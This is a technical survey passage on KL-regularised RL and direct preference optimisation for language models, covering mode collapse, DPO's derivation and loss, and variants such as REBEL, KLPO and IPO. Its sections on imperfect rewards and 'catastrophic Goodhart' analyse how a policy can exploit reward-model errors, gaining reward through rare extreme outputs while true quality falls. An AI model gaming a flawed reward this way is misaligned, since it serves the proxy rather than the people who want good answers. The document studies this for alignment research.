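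Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to reverse KL instead. They observe that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt, has no entropy bonus. They treat it as the zero-temperature case, where the target is a single best response. But minimising forward KL to that target would also produce only that response. Their method minimises squared error over the sampled responses, using a target proportional to exp(r/α) with α positive. On text versions of hard combinatorial problems, it scores 43.9% for solution quality against GRPO's 40.1%, but the gain could come from the softer target as easily as from the different measure of distance.

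Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, use the same equal-reward formula as GX-Chen and colleagues but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Since the optimum keeps correct answers in their original proportions, they attribute reinforcement learning's loss of diversity to optimisation. In their toy problem with 100 actions, two separate blocks of 25 earned a reward, and GRPO covered both blocks at every positive β they tried. The two groups disagree partly because they judge diversity against different baselines. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target diverse only if all high-reward responses have high probability, which rules out a target that inherits very uneven probabilities from the reference model. Nicolicioiu and colleagues ask whether training makes those probabilities more uneven.

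For a pass/fail reward, the Gibbs policy raises the chance of passing on every prompt where the reference sometimes passes and sometimes fails. It therefore also raises pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. Yet *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), which recommends replacing reverse KL with other divergences, reports that pass@k often falls after this kind of training. The exact optimum cannot explain a fall on the training prompts. More likely causes are shared network parameters, unfinished training, poor transfer to new prompts, or the absence of a KL penalty.

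*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives some direct support for the last of these. They trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes. Without a KL term, the variety of its paths kept shrinking even after it found a correct path for every training pair. A KL term preserved variety but sometimes reduced accuracy. This fits the case of β = 0, where all mixtures of correct paths get the same reward, so nothing in the objective restores a path that has become rare by chance.

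GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment also suggests that the target is not the only cause of collapse to a single answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favoured, so some presumably settled on 2. When two answers have equal reward, a Gibbs policy never gives the higher probability to the one that was less likely under the starting model, so the runs that settled on 2 did not reach their target.

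### Changing the target

If the target lacks variety, one can choose another. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good response. In each batch, the algorithm finds the good response z with the highest reference probability and gives every good response y the reward

r(z) + β log [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)].

Other responses keep their usual rewards. In the Gibbs formula, the extra term cancels π_ref(y), so all good responses end up equally likely. In the running example, with β = 0.25 and a threshold of 1, B is the anchor and C's reward drops from 2 to 1.27, so B and C each have a probability of 49%. Mean reward on the original scale falls from 1.94 to 1.47 because reward differences above the threshold no longer affect the probabilities. The method therefore suits pass/fail tasks best. It also equalises the probabilities of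 individual strings, so an idea that can be worded in many ways gets more total probability than an idea with only one wording.

In the task with two numbers, many MARA runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often and were as accurate as ordinary training. The gains were less clear on open-ended questions, for which GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a learned reward model. Ordinary training with the algorithm RLOO produced an average of 3.88 functionally distinct answers per test prompt, compared with 4.14 for MARA with a reverse penalty and 4.62 with a forward penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. Only the forward version's gain clearly exceeded the noise, and a measure based on the meaning of the answers showed no gain for either version. In a drug-design task, MARA found on average 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, though the molecules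 covered about the same range of structures.

Other proposals alter different parts of the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to maximising average reward, which the KL term only counteracts. Its method divides each reward by the policy's current probability of the outcome, so that rare successes count for more and the optimum gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. *SAGE* leaves the reward unchanged and modifies the reference, raising the probability of less common lines of reasoning where the model is uncertain. All of these proposals give up the conservatism of the ordinary Gibbs policy, which departs from the reference only when rewards differ.

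### When the reward is wrong

Let V be a response's true quality and X the reward model's error, so that training uses the reward V + X. The variance identity extends to this case. As 1/β increases, mean true quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true quality and reward under the current Gibbs policy. Mean true quality therefore rises while this covariance is positive and falls once it becomes negative.

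Suppose that the true qualities of A, B and C in the running example are 0, 1 and 0, and that the reward model overrates C. Mean true quality is then the probability of B. As β decreases, it rises from 0.30 under the reference to 0.38 at β = 1.12, then falls to 0.05 at β = 0.25 and continues towards zero. Mean reward rises throughout, so this is overoptimisation, and it occurs here at the exact optimum for each β.

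Errors do less harm when they are independent of true quality. If V is true quality and X is the error, the factor exp((V + X)/β) is the product of a factor in V and a factor in X, so V and X stay independent under the Gibbs policy. The covariance between V and the reward V + X is then the variance of V, so expected true quality never falls as β decreases. If V and X are both normally distributed with equal variance, exactly half of any gain in reward is a gain in quality.

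Very large errors in the reward can make the penalty ineffective. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if e^(tx) Pr(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t, which means that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Their first theorem is that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, there are policies with arbitrarily high mean reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the reference.

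The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of exceptionally high rewards by a tiny amount. Suppose that under the reference model the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. A policy that raises the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the mean reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference model. Raising the chance of exceeding a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the reward were normally distributed with variance 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 112.5 nats.

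Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, where the text so far and the next token determine the next state, and the reward depends on the finished text. If the heavy tail comes from the error and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy gets an enormous reward but barely improves quality. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

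When the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every β. Z is therefore infinite, so the Gibbs policy doesn't exist and the penalised objective has no maximum. Penalising the KL divergence is also no longer equivalent to capping it, since even a tiny cap permits unlimited reward.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist near the reference but doesn't show that training will reach them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, possibly along with true quality. They worry more about a cap on divergence, because once reward is large, a policy with a fixed divergence can gain more reward by making rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

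Light tails give a better result but require strong assumptions. If the divergence is bounded, the mean of a light-tailed quantity is bounded too, and the gain in that mean goes to zero as the divergence does. By another theorem, if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, mean true quality goes to infinity as β goes to zero. This theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than the paper's definition of light-tailed. A reward that exceeds x with probability e^(−x) meets that definition, yet Z is infinite whenever β is 1 or less. Tails that fall faster than every exponential, such as those of the normal distribution, avoid the problem.

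Independence is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems not to hold in practice. It isn't enough for the error to average zero at each level of quality. In their counterexample, true quality V has a standard normal distribution, and the error has variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Selecting for ever higher reward then picks responses with large errors, whose true quality cannot exceed 1. They suspect that some form of dependence explains the overoptimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2023.

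The difficulty also arises without KL regularisation. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only the responses whose reward exceeds a threshold. Under somewhat stronger conditions, as the threshold rises without limit, true quality returns to its starting average if the independent error in the reward is heavy-tailed, and grows without limit if the error is light-tailed.

### The tails of two reward models

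Whether this matters depends on how real reward models behave. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random strings looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's on the written texts. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but random strings are very unlike anything a sensible reference model would produce.

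Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also searched for strings that scored unusually high. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in mean reward, whereas the heavy-tail theorem requires a large gain for a small divergence.

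The evidence favours light tails, but it covers only two fairly small models, and there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, too many for any search to cover. The measurements are also of the whole reward rather than its error alone, though a light-tailed reward would be unusual if its error were heavy-tailed. Strictly, a model with a finite context has finitely many inputs, so its reward always has a maximum and Z is finite. The theorem describes approximately what happens when that maximum is very large.

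A developer can rule out the heavy-tail problem by bounding the reward, and a pass/fail reward is already bounded. But clipping the reward causes problems where extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would ignore huge losses if its reward had a floor. A bounded reward can also still be wrong, as it was for the worthless C in the running example.

### How much data the penalty saves

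A learner that estimates the reward from data will make errors, and the penalty reduces the loss from small errors. By the gap identity, a policy's loss is β times its divergence from the Gibbs policy, and this divergence grows with the square of a small reward error. If the running example's learner overestimates C's reward by 0.1 at β = 1, its policy loses 0.0011 in penalised score. An overestimate of 0.2 loses 0.0047, about four times as much. Estimation error typically shrinks as 1/√n with n samples, so the loss shrinks as 1/n.

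In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) turn this into a bound on the number of samples. Earlier analyses gave a bound of about 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the best penalised score, the same as without a penalty. The new bound is about D²/β² + 1/(βε), up to factors for the size of the reward class and the desired confidence. They also prove that, on the hardest problems, any algorithm needs at least the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε² samples, up to similar factors. The penalty therefore helps when ε is smaller than β, reducing the number of samples by a factor of about β/ε, which is ten when β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

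D² measures coverage as the largest ratio of the squared difference between two candidate reward functions on any one response to their average squared difference on the reference's responses. If D² is small, a reward model that is accurate on the reference's responses cannot be badly wrong elsewhere. The algorithm first collects ratings on the reference's responses and fits a reward. It then collects more ratings on responses from the resulting Gibbs policy and fits the reward again. Because the first stage only has to get the reward roughly right, D² adds to the number of samples needed instead of multiplying it.

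These results require strong assumptions. The true reward must be bounded and realisable, coverage must be good, and an oracle must compute the exact Gibbs policy for any estimated reward. With preference pairs, Zhao and colleagues also assume the Bradley–Terry model, and the required sample sizes include an extra factor of e^B, where B is the bound on the reward. For B = 10 that factor is about 22,000, so the result is more useful for understanding how the required sample size grows than for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

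Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studies multi-step problems in which the rewards are known and the learner queries a simulator to find out where actions lead. With K state-action pairs and an effective horizon of H steps, the learner needs about KH³/(ε max{ε, β}) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors and a smaller term. Liu proves a matching lower bound over a wide range of ε. The best previous guarantee for the fast regime grew as H⁵. In simulations of a small problem, the loss fell as 1/√N at first and as 1/N later, where N is the number of samples per pair, and the rate changed where the formula predicts. In text generation, by contrast, the effect of adding a token is known and the reward is uncertain, so the analysis by Zhao and colleagues is closer to RLHF.

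In both cases ε measures the loss on the penalised objective, which partly explains why learning becomes easier. A very strong penalty requires no data, because copying the reference is nearly optimal. At β = 4 in the running example, copying scores 0.500 and the best possible score is 0.559. If the goal is raw reward, β has to be small enough that the penalty lowers the reward by no more than ε. Liu shows that this brings back the 1/ε² rate. The shortfall bound leads to the same conclusion for single responses, because it guarantees a loss of at most ε in reward only if β is no more than ε/log(1/π_ref(best)). When the best response has a reference probability below 37%, that β is smaller than ε, and the reduction in data disappears.

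## How preference pairs teach the update without reinforcement learning

The Gibbs formula gives the policy for a given reward. DPO inverts the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fits that reward to people's choices. Because the policy's own probabilities define the reward, fitting the reward trains the policy, so DPO doesn't need the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF.

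### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the Gibbs formula gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x).

Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The term β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward. Anyone with both models can compute it for a given response by adding up token log-probabilities. The term β log Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt. The running example at β = 1 shows this.

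| Response | Reward | Gibbs probability ÷ reference probability | Implicit reward | Reward − implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.464 | −0.768 | 0.768 |
| B | 1 | 1.262 | 0.232 | 0.768 |
| C | 2 | 3.430 | 1.232 | 0.768 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater's choice depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels when we subtract one reward from the other:

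P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log [π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]).

C's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1.232 − 0.232 = 1, so the formula predicts that raters choose C over B with probability σ(1) = 0.73, the same probability that the original rewards give. The normalising term would not cancel in a score for a single response or in a comparison between answers to two different prompts.

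### The loss

Nobody knows π* in advance, so Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy π_θ in its place, where θ stands for the network's parameters. They then choose the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

L(θ) = −E log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]),

where y_w is again the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. This is the reward-model loss from RLHF with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's output. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, remarks that people often overlook this and think of DPO as training a policy with no reward model at all. For each pair, the program needs four numbers: the log-probabilities of both responses under both models.

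Before training, the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero. The predicted probability is 50% for every pair, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If many raters compare B with C, the average loss on these comparisons is 0.582 at the Gibbs policy, and no policy can have a lower one, because 27% of the raters choose B. If raters also compare A with B and C, the best fit has B's log-ratio 1 above A's and C's log-ratio 1 above B's. The only probabilities that have those differences and add up to one are (0.279, 0.379, 0.343), the Gibbs policy.

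With few comparisons, DPO and an ideal RLHF run still produce the same policy, with the same errors. If ten raters compare B with C and eight choose C, a reward model fits a gap of log(8/2) = 1.386. Exact optimisation at β = 1 then multiplies the odds of C against B by 4, from 1/3 to 4/3, and the DPO loss is lowest at the same odds. Both methods overestimate the true gap of 1, because that gap implies a 73% chance of choosing C and 80% of this sample chose it.

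The cancellation also works for rankings of several responses. In the Plackett–Luce model, the rater picks one response as the best, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(reward), then picks again from those that remain. With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. In the running example, the ranking C, B, A has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49. Each factor compares responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels from it. Rafailov and colleagues derive a ranking version of the loss, which Lambert says practitioners use far less than the version for pairs.

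### The gradient

Let u be the margin, meaning the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). The reference model's terms in u do not depend on θ, so

∇L = −β E[σ(−u) × (∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x))].

Gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction to ∇L. The difference in brackets therefore raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight σ(−u) is the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the choice the rater did not make. It starts at 0.5 for every pair. If the rejected response has the higher implicit reward by 2, the weight is 0.88, and if the chosen response is ahead by 2, the weight is 0.12. Training therefore works hardest on the pairs whose order is wrong. (An appendix to the DPO paper swaps the two responses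 in this weight, but the main text has them the right way round.)

The weight also determines where training settles. At the Gibbs policy, 73% of the comparisons between B and C favour C, and each raises the odds of C against B with weight 0.27. The other 27% favour B and lower those odds with weight 0.73. Both products are 0.197, so the two effects cancel. With equal weights, the odds of C against B would grow without limit because more comparisons favour C. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight could make the model's text degenerate. Even with the weight, the margin grows without limit if every rater chooses C, because no comparisons favour B.

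The loss depends on the margin, not on the level of either probability. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* that the chosen response can become less likely during training as long as the rejected one falls faster. Suppose the data contain only comparisons of B with C. A policy that gives A 90%, B 5.25% and C 4.75% fits those comparisons as well as the Gibbs policy does, although A is the worst response and C has lost half its probability. A separate reward model would have no information about A either. DPO can recover the Gibbs policy only if the comparisons link all the responses the policy might give, directly or through a chain of pairs.

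### One implicit reward for every set of preferences

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] does not limit which preferences DPO can learn. They call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices and give the same Gibbs policy. If β is positive and the reference gives every response a positive probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form β log [π/π_ref], where π is a probability distribution.

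To find one such reward, take any member of the class and subtract β log Z(x). By the inverted Gibbs formula, the remainder is β times the log-ratio of that reward's Gibbs policy. To see that there is only one, suppose that policies π and π′ have implicit rewards that differ by f(x). Then

π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β).

Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), because each policy's probabilities add up to one. So f(x) = 0, and the two policies are the same.

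In the running example, the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (5, 6, 7) are equivalent, and both give the implicit rewards (−0.768, 0.232, 1.232). These are the only rewards in their equivalence class for which Z = 1. Developers of ordinary reward models often fix the level of the reward by making its average zero, whereas DPO fixes it by setting Z = 1. The Gibbs formula then becomes π = π_ref exp(r/β), with no unknown normaliser.

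With an unrestricted policy, the change of variables therefore loses nothing, because any pattern of choices that a reward can explain under the Bradley–Terry model can be explained equally well by the implicit reward of some policy. A real network cannot express every policy, and therefore cannot express every implicit reward, so DPO and RLHF may reach different results. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) also requires Z to be finite. In the earlier example where the reward is response length, Z is infinite at β = 1, so that reward has no implicit form at that temperature.

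*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* also proves the converse. If the implicit reward of any policy π_θ is used as the reward in the penalised objective, the score of a policy q is a constant minus β KL(q || π_θ), so π_θ is the unique optimum. The policy is therefore optimal for its own implicit reward at every step of DPO training, and training only has to improve how well that reward predicts people's choices.

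### What DPO avoids and what it still assumes

RLHF with PPO usually involves four networks: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value network (or critic), which predicts the reward that a partial response will earn. DPO needs only the policy and the reference. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note that the value network adds to PPO's computation and memory use. Reinforcement learning uses the value network's predictions to reduce noise, since rewards vary from prompt to prompt for reasons unrelated to the policy's choices. Rafailov and colleagues identify β log Z(x) as the ideal amount to subtract from the rewards for a prompt. Subtracting it doesn't change the optimum but can make the gradient much less noisy. Some earlier projects instead subtracted the reward of a human-written answer, in effect estimating the correction from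 one sample. DPO needs no correction because β log Z(x) cancels within each preference pair.

DPO also doesn't generate text during training. The reference model's log-probabilities for the dataset never change, so a developer can compute them once and store them. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory compared with running both models at the same time.

The responses must still be generated before training. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling two responses to each prompt from the reference model and having people choose between them. When a public dataset's responses came from a model that isn't available, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference, to bring the reference closer to the data. The derivation itself doesn't require the pairs to come from the reference. Given unlimited comparisons and an unrestricted policy, any way of sampling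 pairs that links all the responses, directly or through other responses, leads to the same Gibbs policy. The choice of pairs matters when comparisons are scarce or the network can't represent every policy.

DPO keeps RLHF's assumption that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a single underlying reward. The DPO loss needs a labelled pair of responses for every prompt, whereas RLHF's separate reward model can also score the policy's answers to prompts that no rater has seen.

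### What β does when nobody measures the KL

In RLHF, β weights a penalty on the KL divergence, which the developer estimates from the policy's own responses. The DPO loss contains no such estimate. Liu and colleagues describe its KL constraint as implicit because it enters through the reference model. In this loss, β multiplies the log-ratios between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities to convert them into rewards.

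If raters choose C over B 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies a reward gap of 1, whatever β is. To match the gap, the policy must raise the log-odds of C against B by 1/β.

| β | Factor by which the odds of C against B grow |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 2.72 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 |

With a smaller β, the policy must move further from the reference to fit the same choices. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5. At 0.05 the factor is almost half a billion, although training may stop well before the policy fits the data exactly.

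The preference data also give β a definite scale, because a reward gap of 1 always corresponds to a 73% preference.

In DPO, β determines the KL distance only for a given dataset and reference, although Lambert writes that it sets the distance explicitly. More consistent raters push the policy further from the reference at the same β. In the running example, the divergence at the optimum is 0.297 nats when β = 1. If raters chose C over B and B over A 98% of the time, the implied rewards would be 0, 4 and 8, and the divergence at the same β would be 2.02 nats.

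During training, β also controls how quickly a pair's gradient weight, σ(−u), falls as the model learns to prefer the chosen response. Once the chosen response's log-ratio is 5 higher than the rejected one's, this weight is 0.007 at β = 1 but 0.38 at β = 0.1. The gradient is also multiplied by β, so at a given learning rate, a small β makes the first updates smaller, but they shrink more slowly.

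### Fitting the same condition to rewards

DPO is one way to make a policy satisfy the equation

β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r(x,y) − β log Z(x)

for every response. If a program or a reward model supplies numerical rewards, several other supervised losses have the same target.

The oldest of these is weighted likelihood, which imitates sampled responses and gives more weight to the better ones. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) applies it to general reinforcement learning. Its algorithm starts from a random policy, stores the actions it tries, and uses supervised regression to fit a value function to the observed returns. It then trains a new policy, also by supervised regression, to imitate the stored actions, each with weight exp(advantage/β), where the advantage is the observed return minus the predicted value.

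For language models, the corresponding weight on a response drawn from the reference is exp(r/β)/Z(x). In the running example at β = 1, the weights on A, B and C are 0.464, 1.262 and 3.430. Out of 1,000 responses from the reference, about 600 are A, 300 are B and 100 are C. After weighting, these count as 279, 379 and 343, which match the Gibbs proportions. If the responses come from some other model μ, each weight is also multiplied by π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x).

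Huang and colleagues train on a fixed pool of 32 responses per prompt with a pass/fail reward, and estimate Z by rescaling the weights to average one across the pool. If four of the 32 are correct, each correct response gets a weight of about 8, so prompts that the model rarely solves count for more. At β = 0.1, a failed response gets 1/22,026 of the weight of a correct one, so weighted likelihood is close to plain imitation of correct answers. Failed responses lose probability only because correct ones gain it, whereas DPO explicitly pushes down the probability of the rejected response.

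Another approach is to treat the equation as a regression problem and minimise the squared difference between its two sides. *REBEL* (2024) removes the normaliser in the same way as DPO, by subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another response to the same prompt. The loss on a pair is

(β log [π_θ(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π_θ(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] − [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)])².

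For C and B, the loss is 1 at the reference and 0 at the Gibbs policy. DPO has to infer the reward gap from how often raters disagree, while REBEL takes it as a numerical input. REBEL repeats the regression on new responses, each time using the latest policy as the reference. It needs neither a value network nor the clipping that PPO uses to limit its updates. According to *REBEL*, the method matches and sometimes beats more complicated algorithms on language modelling and guided image generation.

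With a single response, the normaliser doesn't cancel, so the regression needs a value for β log Z(x). *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) analyses the effect of approximating β log Z(x) with the average reward, as developers did when training the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2. In the running example, the average is 0.5 and the true value is 0.768. Substituting 0.5 into the equation gives probabilities of 0.364, 0.495 and 0.448, which add up to 1.31, so no policy can satisfy it. The least-squares fit is (0.330, 0.393, 0.276), which has a divergence of 0.190 nats from the reference, compared with 0.297 for the Gibbs policy. In this example, the error in the normaliser acts like an extra penalty for moving away from the reference.

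Zhang's substitute for the normaliser, introduced earlier, adds a KL term to the average reward. It is part of a method called KL-regularised policy optimisation (KLPO), which treats the normaliser as an adjustable number c and picks the value that gives the smallest squared error. In any least-squares fit, the best constant is an average. Here it is the average of r minus β times the log-ratio, taken over responses from the policy μ that generated the data:

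c = mean reward under μ + β KL(μ || π_θ).

In the running example, with the reference as μ, c starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.768 as the policy approaches the Gibbs policy. In practice, a developer can sample several responses to a prompt, compute r minus β times the log-ratio for each, and subtract the group's average. Zhang proves that the resulting loss equals REBEL's loss averaged over all pairs in the group, up to a constant factor. With only one response, the difference from the average is always zero, so the model learns nothing.

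KLPO also makes μ the reference policy in the penalty, for a practical reason. When a model works through long tasks with tools, several machines generate text with an old copy of the model while another updates the latest version. The usual correction multiplies each response's contribution by π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x). If the new model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old one did, this ratio is about 21,000. PPO clips such ratios, which biases the update. Zhang shows that the gradient of the squared loss with a fixed normaliser equals the gradient of the penalised objective without the ratio. The two probabilities enter the gradient only through their log-ratio, which is about 10 in this example.

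Sampling a group of long responses takes a lot of compute, so Zhang also derives a version for individual tokens. A token's reward is its advantage under μ. These advantages average to zero under μ, so the constant c is β times the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which can be calculated exactly. The advantages are unknown, but the reward of the finished response can replace them. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged if training subtracts from each token's gradient the average of that gradient over μ's next tokens. Training then needs one response per prompt and no value network. However, the target is generally not the Gibbs policy for whole responses.

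For whole responses, these methods share the Gibbs policy π* as their optimum when they use the exact normaliser or KLPO's fitted constant and the network can express π*. If the network cannot express it, the methods may produce different policies. Suppose the network must always give A twice the probability of B, as the reference does. In the running example at β = 1, weighted likelihood then gives C a probability of 34%, optimising the penalised objective directly gives 37%, and the squared loss with the exact normaliser gives 40%. The results differ because weighted likelihood minimises KL(π* || π), optimising the penalised objective minimises KL(π || π*), and the squared loss minimises the average of log²(π/π*) over the sampled responses.

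KLPO's reference moves with the data, so repeated rounds lower the effective temperature, as in policy mirror descent. Older versions of the model also have different Gibbs policies from newer ones, and Zhang proves that training on a mixture of their responses produces a compromise between those policies, even if the network is unrestricted. So far, the support for KLPO comes from proofs, and Zhang lists large-scale evaluation among the next steps.

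## Proofs of where direct preference training and reinforcement learning part

DPO and RLHF lead to the same Gibbs policy if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons are plentiful and link every response the policy might give, and the network can express the Gibbs policy. Real training never meets all of these conditions. Theorists have dropped them one at a time and found that some of the resulting failures affect only DPO, while others also affect RLHF.

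### When every label agrees

Suppose every rater who compares B with C chooses C. DPO's loss on the pair, −log σ(u), then approaches zero as the margin u grows, but it never reaches a minimum, whatever the value of β. Reducing the loss to 0.01 requires a margin of 4.6, which means a log-ratio gap of 4.6 at β = 1 and of 46 at β = 0.1. With a smaller β, the policy must therefore move further to reach the same loss.

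If one response always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite reward gap between them. The Gibbs formula then gives the losing response zero probability at every finite β, so the KL penalty does not restrain the policy on that pair. Azar, Guo and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), and Fisch, Zayats and colleagues restate their argument in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024).

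Labels can be unanimous even when opinion is divided, because most datasets have only one or a few labels per pair. If 73% of people prefer C to B, the labels will be unanimous 4% of the time with ten raters, 41% of the time with three, and always with one.

Fisch and colleagues analyse DPO's optimum in an extreme case, where no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. A policy then minimises the loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response any probability above zero. If the only comparison in the data is one in which C beat B, a policy that gives A 99.9%, C 0.1% and B 0% has zero loss, even though A is the worst response and C started at 10%.

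They also study a model that picks each word independently of the others. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, the chosen response is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the cat ran". The shared words cancel out of the margin, so gradient descent only raises the score of "sat" and lowers that of "ran". At the start, each of the 64 possible three-word strings has a probability of 1.6%. By the time the score of "sat" has risen by 5, "sat sat sat" has a probability of 96% and "the cat sat" has 0.004%, yet the loss has fallen throughout. A real language model takes context into account and need not fail like this, but its loss also depends only on the margin between the two responses.

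The remedy that Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In the notation used here, the loss on a pair is

(β log [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1)².

The loss is lowest at a margin of 1 and increases at larger margins. When raters disagree and a share p of them choose C, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2p − 1, whereas DPO's loss is lowest at log [p/(1 − p)].

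| Share choosing C | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.46 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 0.96 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 |

IPO and DPO therefore have different targets even with unlimited data. IPO's target is the Gibbs policy of a different reward, based on how often each response wins its comparisons. If raters compare all three pairs in the running example equally often, IPO at β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.470, 0.353 and 0.177, compared with 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343 for DPO. IPO does not need the Bradley–Terry model, but it hardly distinguishes a 98% preference from a unanimous one.

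### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues allow the Bradley–Terry model but apply the restraint elsewhere. They fit an ordinary reward model to the preference data, then train the policy so that its implicit rewards match the reward model's scores, using REBEL's loss on a fixed dataset. The reward model scores the responses once, before policy training, so the policy still learns without generating text.

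They prove in their first theorem that minimising this loss gives the RLHF optimum if the rewards are finite, the reference gives every response a positive probability, every possible pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data, and the policy is unrestricted. This holds because the loss is zero only if the implicit reward and the target reward differ by a constant for each prompt, and the Gibbs policy is the only policy with that property.

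Finite reward scores give the policy a finite target, so if the reward model scores C 3 points above B after ten unanimous votes for C, the target is a log-ratio gap of 3/β. But the reward model's own loss also keeps falling as its scores move apart, so RLHF too relies on early stopping or regularisation, and the 3-point gap depends on how the developer applied them. The advantage of a separate reward model is that a developer can regularise it, make it larger than the policy, and use it to score responses that no rater has seen.

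Since a single reward model may be wrong, Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version. The policy maximises its improvement over the reference, less the KL penalty, under whichever reward model in a given set makes that improvement smallest. They show that the optimum is the Gibbs policy closest to the reference, as measured by KL(π_ref || π), among those that the set's reward models imply. This requires the set to contain every weighted average of its members. Without this condition, the result can fail. With two responses that are equally likely under the reference and just two reward models, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the pessimistic optimum is the reference itself, which is not the Gibbs policy for either model.

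In practice, a multiple of KL(π_ref || π) is added to the distillation loss or to DPO's own loss. This term becomes infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to any response that the reference can give, so even without distillation it stops DPO from driving the probability of response B to zero.

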